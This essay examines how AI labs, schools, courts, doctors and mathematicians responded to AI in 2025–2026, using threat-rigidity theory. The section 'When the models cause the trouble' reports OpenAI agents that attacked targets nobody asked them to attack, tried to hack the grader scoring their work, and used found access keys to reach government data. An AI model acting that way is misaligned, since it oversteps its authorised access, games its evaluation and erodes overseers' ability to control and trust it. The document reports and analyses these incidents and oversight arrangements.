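Meta reorganised its AI work several times in 2025, after developers responded coolly to its Llama 4 models in April. In June it agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and recruited Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division. In August it split the division into four groups. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the small group that builds its most advanced models. In November its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had long argued that language models alone would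 not lead to human-level intelligence, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

Meta's spending and concentration of authority fit the pattern Gilbert found at newspapers, but its routines fit less well. Wang came from outside, and the group Meta spared worked separately from the rest, two conditions that had loosened routines at the newspapers. Meta also began to reconsider one of its best-known practices, publishing the weights of its models (the numbers that let anyone run them). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released.

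The basic training method changed much less, at Meta and elsewhere. Labs still train a large model on a great deal of data and then improve it through further training. Meta lost a prominent critic of that approach when LeCun left. But the approach was still producing better models, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so keeping it may have been good judgement. A lab that kept using it long after results had stopped improving would be a better example of rigidity.

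Rivalry has more clearly affected what information labs share with outsiders than what reaches their own leaders. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind told reporters that the company had started holding back some generative AI papers for six months. A company can have good commercial reasons for this, but if other labs also publish less, each will have to discover the same problems for itself, and the field will become more segmented even if no one decided to end cooperation.

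### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Labs also publish rules for handling dangerous models, mostly as if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the lab must block the dangerous questions and protect the model from theft before releasing it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. All three have revised their policies since then, and have made some of their promises depend on what other labs do.

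| Lab | Revisions in 2025 and 2026 | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to leave out some insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training on its own if safeguards fell behind | It would delay development if it thought the risk of catastrophe was significant and also believed that it led the race |
| OpenAI | In April 2025 it simplified its risk levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk | It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
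| Google DeepMind | In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control | Its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones |

To use its exception, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception in a footnote since October 2024, so the idea predates OpenAI's code red.

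The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a dangerous model is already available to everyone, one lab's restraint may prevent little harm and lose it customers. But one lab's exception can set off another's. Suppose lab A wrongly concludes that lab B has released a model without safeguards, and relaxes its own. Lab C sees this and does the same. Lab B, which had kept its safeguards, now has two rivals with weaker ones and a reason to follow them.

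Anthropic argued in 2026 that the world would not be safer if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Competition explains the labs' policy changes better than rigidity does. A rigid lab would have kept its 2023 policy whether or not it still made sense, but these labs weakened some parts of theirs and extended others to cover new dangers.

### When the models cause the trouble

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a different kind of threat because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the "grader", the system scoring their work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve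 months, and that every lab should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

OpenAI stopped part of its training after an autonomous cyberattack, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). On 25 September, it disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later, it paused the training of its latest models, the second halt in three months according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one incident, agents found developers' access keys and used them to reach Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

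OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The pause counts against threat rigidity, because training models is what a frontier lab has practised most. The company also warned the agencies involved.

OpenAI's disclosures may still have been incomplete. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this. A company that investigates itself chooses where to look and what to publish, so outsiders who can see its internal records are a useful check.

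In September Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, people from an independent organisation who have roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. By mid-October Anthropic had given such access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

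After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR published an awkward estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. Executives trying to restrict information would be very unlikely to have given METR this access. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a lab under more pressure could choose a friendlier evaluator or end the access.

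### Letters and resignations

Staff had started to press for a slowdown before their chief executives did. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on it, and later reached 1,171. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

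The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing such arrangements themselves before the government got involved. Senior people at competing companies who sign the same text are still talking to one another, which is evidence against segmentation, although signing a statement is easier than delaying a product.

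Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs.

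In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with starting the new push for reform. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it. Amodei gave two other reasons for wanting to slow down: the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to help build its successors.

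Staw and colleagues expected people who blame their own organisation to dissent openly. Employees who have stayed are also uneasy. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. This tentatively supports the less familiar half of the theory, but researchers did not ask the staff beforehand whom they blamed or whether they expected to succeed, as a proper test would require.

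Resignations can also narrow the information leaders receive. If a ten-person release committee loses its three sceptics, the chief executive will hear fewer objections, even though nobody has silenced anyone. Bengio's advice might therefore make the labs more rigid, unless the people who leave put more pressure on the labs from outside than they could have from within.

### The proposal to slow everyone down

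Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the direction. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported. The standard formula is

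perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. A limit of this kind might stop labs from going below an agreed number until they had better safeguards. Inspectors could check a single number fairly easily. But the limit would have the same loophole as rules based on training compute, because a model could become more capable in other ways while its perplexity stayed the same.

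Amodei went into more detail on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a US law with five main elements:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A lab would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.
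- The government could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

If a lab finished such a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would prevent its engineers from using the model to help build its successor until 30 April. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before it speeds up work on the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

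On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own appeal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable a superintelligence can become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) was sarcastic about Altman running one of the biggest labs while wishing that someone would do something.

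### Sacks's objections

Sacks had made a similar point in September, arguing that labs which want to slow down don't need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true of a single lab, but it doesn't address the letter's argument about competitive pressure. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

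After the November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep smaller ones out. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big labs with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while developers of many small custom models cannot. If each assessment cost $10 million, for example, one would take 0.05% of the revenue of a lab earning $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million.

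The objection is strongest if the law covers small developers. Amodei's outline is mainly about frontier companies, so a sensible threshold would exempt most start-ups. But lawmakers would have to decide which companies count as frontier companies, and safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

Two of Amodei's other requests would add to Anthropic's own costs, which is odd if the company only wants protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed the rules. Anthropic may still gain from a reputation for safety, so self-interest and a sincere fear of AI could both lead it to support the same policy.

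### How much the labs slowed down

Anthropic has acted on some of its proposals without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve model capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

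These are real decisions about staff and schedules, but they may have little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that effect.

| Step | Median effect in Lifland's model |
|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
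| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues as AI progress speeds up | The same milestones come about 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
| The six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |

The last figure is so low because Anthropic's researchers will keep working while the pretraining run is delayed. Lifland thinks it is a slight underestimate and warns that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. Those figures are also based on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

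Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate and supposes, as an optimistic case, that Anthropic is only six model generations away from dangerously powerful AI. Six such waits would total 84 days. Amodei responds to doubts about the six-week delay by saying it is substantial in an industry where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He has also promised to extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

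Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have affected the price that day, but the rise does not suggest that the delay was an expensive sacrifice.

OpenAI's pauses did not visibly slow its releases either. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, between the two pauses, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, less than eight weeks after the second pause began. A lab can keep releasing models it has already trained, so the pauses may have affected later models more.

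The labs have made much less progress on restraint that would bind all of them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, even though other chief executives had supported the general idea. VandeHei and Allen note that there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after his first essay. President Trump had agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". For now, labs have only voiced support for collective limits, whereas individual labs have put the pauses, staff transfers and evaluators' access into practice.

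No competitor has seriously tested Anthropic's delay yet. If another lab releases a much better model before January, Anthropic's executives will have to deal with both threats at once. They could still extend the delay, as Amodei has promised to do if the safety work is unfinished, or they could put everyone to work on catching up, as Altman did in December 2025.

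## How have professions responded to AI?

Anthropic's executives could postpone a training run because they run the company, but no one has that kind of authority over medicine or law. A doctor answers to a licensing board, an employer and perhaps a specialist association, and a medical school decided years ago what the doctor would learn. If the association recommends an AI tool, the doctor's hospital may still refuse to buy it, and the board may discipline a doctor who relies on it.

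Firms can adjust faster than professions. *Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies in the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI soon cut back on advertising for some organising skills relative to less exposed companies, by an estimated 23% for dividing up tasks and 21.3% for coordination. Advertisements show what employers expected from AI, not how they had reorganised, and other economic changes that year may have hit the exposed companies harder. Still, a medical association has no comparable way to change what hospitals look for when hiring within 12 months.

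This makes both theories harder to apply. If a licensing board takes a decision away from its members, control becomes more concentrated in the board, but the schools and employers may be as free as before. If the board and the schools disagree about AI, they may already have disagreed about most things for decades.

### Competition for tasks

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for control of tasks. He called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". Professions claim jurisdiction in the media, in law and at work. Pharmacists who want to give vaccinations, for example, might persuade the public that they can do it safely, lobby for a law that allows it, and agree with local doctors on who vaccinates whom.

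Abbott also thought that professions differ from other occupations because they use abstract knowledge to take over new kinds of work. *The system of professions*, a review written about 30 years after Abbott's book, describes how librarians faced microfilm and then computers. Cataloguing became simple enough for clerical staff, but librarians also gained new work in schools. Taking on new work in this way is the opposite of falling back on habit. According to the review, however, Abbott's theory can suggest where professions will compete for work but not which will win.

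*Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) lists the ways Abbott thought such contests could end. The table applies them to an invented case in which AI has learned to write wills.

| Outcome | What it would mean for wills |
|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | Only lawyers may use the AI to write a will |
| Subordinate jurisdiction | Paralegals use it under a lawyer's control |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | Lawyers define what a good will is, but anyone may produce one |
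| Division of labour | AI companies handle simple wills and lawyers handle complicated estates |
| Advisory jurisdiction | Lawyers advise the AI company but do not control its product |
| Client differentiation | Rich clients see a lawyer and everyone else uses the AI |

Sako and her co-authors expected professions with "protective" control, which shield their work from outsiders, to give digital tasks to their own members or to subordinates. They expected professions with "connective" control to share the tasks with equals such as data scientists. They treated American law as more protective than British law, and traditional British law firms as more protective than newer kinds of legal business. Job advertisements from 2014 to 2020 supported their expectations. Protective control was also associated with a smaller pay premium for digital skills.

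The two countries' legal systems differ in many other ways, and the data end before ChatGPT. But the study suggests checking whether a profession was already protective in 2014. If it was, a long-standing interest in controlling its work explains its attempt to keep control of AI in 2026 better than threat rigidity does.

### New York's schools ban ChatGPT, then change their minds

School districts have more control over teaching than teachers' associations do, so the best-documented responses in education come from the districts that employ teachers. New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, a month after Los Angeles did the same (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

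Worried about cheating, New York City school officials added ChatGPT to an existing list of restricted websites that also included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube (Klein, 2023, *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*). This looks like threat rigidity, because they applied a routine for keeping students from watching films in class to a program that could write students' homework and that students could still use on their phones at home.

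In May 2023 the chancellor, David Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked AI's potential. Leaders seldom admit that fear influenced a decision, but Banks was defending a change of policy, which may have affected how he described the ban.

The district changed course after about four months. Its leaders had seen teachers at a middle school in Queens use ChatGPT to plan lessons, debate the ethics of AI and investigate its accuracy with students. In October the district announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*). If the ban was a rigid response, it did not last, because officials learned from teachers who were using ChatGPT.

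### The 2026 moratorium

In March 2026 the New York City Department of Education (2026) proposed a traffic-light system for AI and promised to involve parents, teachers and students more deeply. Most student uses were "yellow", which left the decision to individual teachers. After an intense backlash, the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark".

On 2 September, eight days before term began, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a much stricter policy for one school year. The table draws on *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) and the district's page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

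| Who | Main rules for 2026–27 |
|---|---|
| Students up to 8th grade, when most are 13 or 14 | No generative AI, with exceptions such as assistive technology for disabled students |
| High school students | Two 45-minute lessons about AI. Up to 50,000 students can take part in trials of five AI tools, and some career courses can use AI |
| Teachers | May use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work, but not to grade students or decide whether they move up a year |

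The first rule covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. It resembles the 2023 ban, but officials consulted the public in the spring before adopting it, and they planned a coalition of students, teachers, parents and experts to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. The fixed end date, trials and wider range of advisers are signs of caution rather than rigidity.

Political pressure explains the direction of the policy. "Parents forced this," wrote Hidalgo (2026) in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, a commentary from the civic technology group BetaNYC. A majority of the City Council had already endorsed a pause. The policy did move control upwards, since the March draft would have let teachers decide. But some teachers had campaigned for the city to take over that decision, so it is hard to describe the change as leaders seizing control.

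The plan for learning from the pause has a serious gap because all five trials are in high schools. By April the coalition may know something about how 16-year-olds use a maths tutor, but it will have little new local evidence about the younger children the ban covers. Officials also admitted having little hard data on how much AI the schools were already using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

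Enforcing the policy may be difficult too. Officials said they would withdraw 38 programs or disable their AI features, but companies can add AI to other software in an update. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, objected to leaving schools and teachers to work out which products broke the rules (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*).

On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium for all of its roughly 378,000 students. The decision surprised even school district officials, so fewer people may have taken part in it than in New York's. A researcher would need to know who usually takes part in such decisions in Los Angeles before calling this one rigid.

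Most American teachers have neither a ban on AI nor clear instructions for using it. Gallup surveyed 2,069 public-school teachers in February and March 2026 for Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. Only 18% had received formal guidance on using AI in their work, while 48% had received only informal guidance and 34% none. Earlier research had found that six in ten teachers used AI for work. In autumn 2023 the share was 18%, according to RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*. The surveys asked different questions, so the exact growth is uncertain.

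Teachers' habits have changed a good deal, while many of their employers have made no decisions about AI. The employers' inaction is closer to slowness than to threat rigidity. Among teachers with formal guidance on using AI to make materials for students, 69% said the guidance encouraged them to do so, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance.

### Lawyers and invented cases

AI models sometimes cite court judgments that do not exist, and a lawyer who files such a citation misleads the court. American courts have responded by making whoever files a document responsible for checking it. The examples below come from LaGrone's *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (2026), Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) and Henderson's *10th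 Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026).

| Court | Response |
|---|---|
| Florida Supreme Court | People filing documents must certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, or face sanctions |
| Connecticut state courts | They must independently verify citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produces, and could lose the case if they don't |
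| Pennsylvania Supreme Court | An advisory committee was still considering a verification rule in November 2026 |
| US Court of Appeals for the 10th Circuit | A human must review every filing that uses AI |

Courts have applied to AI the old principle that lawyers answer for what they file. The response is familiar, but it suits the problem well because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. None of the courts' rules bans AI. The differences between courts are weak evidence of segmentation, since American states have always run their own courts and the rules are becoming more alike.

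Courts face a harder problem when someone uses AI instead of a lawyer. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre permanently settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life. She later began to distrust her lawyer and uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT, which supported her suspicions. She dismissed him, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate legal purpose, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*.

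Nippon sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026 (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*), accusing it of practising law without a licence. The other claims are abuse of process and interference with a contract (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit*). Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

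Rules against unlicensed practice are one of the main ways the legal profession defends its jurisdiction. But an insurer brought this case to recover its money, so the case is weak evidence of whether lawyers feel threatened. *Designed to Cross* argues that the main problem was the product's lack of a firm barrier between giving legal information and acting as a lawyer, rather than its inaccuracy. A chatbot that cited only real cases could therefore still cause the same problem.

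New York legislators have been considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Such a law would give lawyers more protection, but could also protect clients who can't tell good advice from bad. A better test of the profession's motives would be whether it supports a cheap AI service that independent testing has shown to be safe.

### Medical policy and everyday use

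Doctors have long defended a similar boundary. Sako and her co-authors recall that American radiologists complained when X-ray technicians began to interpret images. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, pathologists resisted laboratory workers who interpreted test results and offered diagnoses. In both cases, doctors accepted help with the work but wanted to keep the judgement for themselves.

The American Medical Association takes much the same position. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. Its policy calls for human involvement at specified points in clinical decisions, and for doctors to step in earlier when the possible harm is greater.

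The American Medical Association's surveys of more than a thousand doctors found that the share using AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. In 2024, about 21% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, but only about 12% used it to help with diagnosis. These figures are self-reported and old by the standards of AI, but they show that many doctors took up AI quickly while the association was insisting on human control.

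The policy and the use are compatible, because a doctor can let AI draft a note and still make the diagnosis. Regulation may also have influenced which uses spread first, because software that only drafts notes generally doesn't need FDA approval as a medical device, whereas diagnostic software often does. The profession's defence of diagnosis began decades before modern AI, so threat rigidity adds little to the explanation.

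### Mathematicians check a proof in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and the company's AI, Claude, had produced together. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians had spent years on it. An AI that can help prove it threatens the expertise they have built their careers on.

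The proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. But the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also checked a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, that had appeared on 25 November.

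The checking was fast because, with Lean, a computer confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. People mainly have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption. They can do this without understanding the whole argument, which may take much longer.

Theoretical computer scientists had an even stronger reason to feel threatened. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis implied that, for any method, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n.

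Suppose a method took 2^√n steps. Going from 100 variables to 400 would raise the exponent from 10 to 20, whereas with 2ⁿ steps it would rise from 100 to 400. The actual algorithm could be slower than this and still refute the hypothesis, and it may not be practical.

Many researchers had published results showing that a particular problem is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis removed that reason to think those problems are hard. Yet researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's proof came with a Lean version, so they could start simplifying it without spending months looking for errors.

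These responses are evidence against threat rigidity. Researchers quickly accepted unwelcome information from an outside source and worked on it openly, without waiting for a journal or a governing council. But checking and simplifying proofs are among the skills mathematicians have practised most, so their old routine happened to be the right response. The cases do not show how they would cope if AI made checking and simplifying pointless too.

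The people who responded within days were also those most interested in the results or in Lean. Universities take years to decide whom to hire and what to teach, so a few weeks is too short to judge them. If departments still award doctorates in 2030 for work that an AI can do in an afternoon, the field will look much less flexible than it did in November 2026.

### What surveys of workers add

Professional bodies depend on members who may fear AI more or less than their leaders do. *From Threat Rigidity to Sabotage* (Martins, da Silva Junior and colleagues, 2026) studied 229 IT professionals in eight countries whose workplaces were going through digital change. Those who showed more threat rigidity had more negative emotional reactions and were more likely to engage in sabotage. Threat rigidity was not linked to less team learning, although the researchers had expected it to be.

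The conclusion that threat rigidity "directly drives" sabotage is too strong. Martins and colleagues used partial least squares structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly several measures are connected. The researchers choose which measure affects which, and the method can't confirm that choice. Resentment of the employer could explain both the rigid answers and the sabotage. Someone who has already damaged the system might also become more rigid to justify the damage.

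The result for team learning doesn't show that threat is harmless either. In a sample of 229, a simple correlation has to be at least about 0.13 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the study could have missed a weak effect. The result does suggest that a threatened team may go on learning even when some of its members are sabotaging a system, so measuring learning alone would not reveal the sabotage.

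Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of one organisation for *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*. They measured four kinds of perceived threat and four features of people's jobs, and compared both with whether employees used AI, how often, and how long they had been using it.

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that people with a higher score were more likely to use AI. The other two columns give standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relationship. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

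| What employees reported | Uses AI (odds ratio) | Frequency of use | Time since starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job needs varied skills | 1.37* | 0.15* | 0.13* |
| Freedom in how they work | 1.22* | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| AI adds tasks and responsibilities | 0.98 | 0.06* | 0.17* |
| AI reduces their control | 1.12* | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| AI devalues their skills | 1.04 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| AI lowers their status | 0.90 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

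An odds ratio of 1.37 is a modest effect. If half of one group used AI, about 58% of a group that scored one unit higher for skill variety would use it. Skill variety was the only feature linked to all three outcomes. Freedom at work was linked to whether people used AI, but not to how much they used it.

The links with threat are less consistent. Employees who thought AI reduced their control were slightly more likely to use it, contrary to a simple version of threat rigidity. However, that result and the link between added tasks and frequency only just reached statistical significance. The three models tested 24 relationships, and about one in 20 would appear significant by chance if none were real.

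Reich and colleagues surveyed people at only one point in time, so they could not tell whether using AI changed people's work or their work led them to use AI. People who use AI every day may have more tasks because of it, or they may have turned to AI because they had too much to do. Similarly, varied work may give people more uses for AI, or AI may make their work more varied. People also reported their own AI use, and the models explained only about 3 to 4% of the variation in how often and how long they had used it.

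Most of these employees did not feel very threatened. On a scale from 1 to 5, analysts rated the threat to their status at 2.31 on average, and directors rated it at 1.84. The study therefore offers little evidence about people who expect AI to end their careers. The gap between analysts and directors does show why researchers shouldn't judge a profession's fears by asking its leaders, who may feel safer than everyone else.

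A stronger study would survey workers before their employer introduced AI, follow them for a year and use software logs to measure what they did. If the employer introduced AI in randomly chosen offices first, researchers could also compare those offices with those that did not yet have it. Like the earlier laboratory tests of threat rigidity, this comparison would separate the effect of the threat from existing differences between people who feel threatened and people who don't.

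### Why did the fields respond differently?

Mathematicians may have accepted AI's work so readily because they can check a formal proof quickly, because a wrong proof seldom injures anybody, or because professors with tenure are unlikely to lose their jobs. Comparing tasks within each profession helps to separate these explanations, because the same people do the different tasks. The two middle columns of the table below are rough judgements.

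| Task | Can someone check the AI quickly? | Cost of an error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a lesson | Yes | Low | New York allows teachers to use AI |
| Grading students | Usually | Can be high | New York forbids it |
| Teaching young children | No, the effects may take years to appear | Can be high | New York paused it |
| Citing cases in court | Yes | High | Courts allow AI if someone checks |
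| Advising a client who has no lawyer | No, the client may not know enough | High | Nippon's lawsuit contests it |
| Drafting a doctor's notes | Yes, if the doctor remembers the visit | Can be high | More common than AI diagnosis |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes | Low | Experts accepted major results within days |

In most of the table, professions accept AI where people can check its work quickly. Courts accept it even where mistakes are serious, provided that someone can catch them. The main exception is the rule on grading, because a teacher can usually check an AI's grade about as easily as its lesson plan. The stakes for the student, or the belief that a person should make the decision, probably explain that rule better.

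Job security explains less of the difference between professions' responses. Many teachers in New York's public schools have tenure, as many mathematicians do, but some of those teachers campaigned to keep AI out of their classrooms. Security could still affect how people within a field respond. A tenured professor may enjoy a machine's proof of a famous conjecture more than a doctoral student who has spent three years on a similar problem.

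Professional self-interest is harder to rule out, because in most of the tasks where institutions accept AI, a qualified person remains in charge, which protects both the public and the professional's job. Court filings and Lean proofs are exceptions. Florida's rule lets people without a lawyer file documents if they certify their citations, the same condition it sets for lawyers. Anyone with a suitable computer can check a Lean proof, with or without a mathematics degree.

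## What keeps institutions flexible under threat?

Mathematicians could check a proof of 17 million lines in a day because they had built the proof assistant Lean, and learned to use it, long before they needed it. Other institutions can also prepare, but how they should do it depends on how they are likely to fail. For example, a bigger budget won't help a bakery if its owner has stopped listening to the staff, and if a traders' association has collapsed, a more open-minded baker won't be enough to revive it.

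### Getting people to speak up

In December 1978 the crew of a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned that fuel was low but did not press the point. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

Accidents like this led airlines to train whole crews in what is called crew resource management. Captains practise asking for objections, and juniors practise stating a concern plainly and repeating it if nobody responds. This training addresses the weakness Driskell and Salas described, where first officers failed to take over from a captain who could no longer fly.

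In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of teamwork training for flight crews. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together better afterwards, but the reviewers could not tell whether it made flying safer. Serious crashes are so rare that an airline would need many years of records to see a difference.

Complications are more common in hospitals, so researchers there can measure results. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US Veterans Health Administration hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet done so. The annual death rate after surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. However, the hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists.

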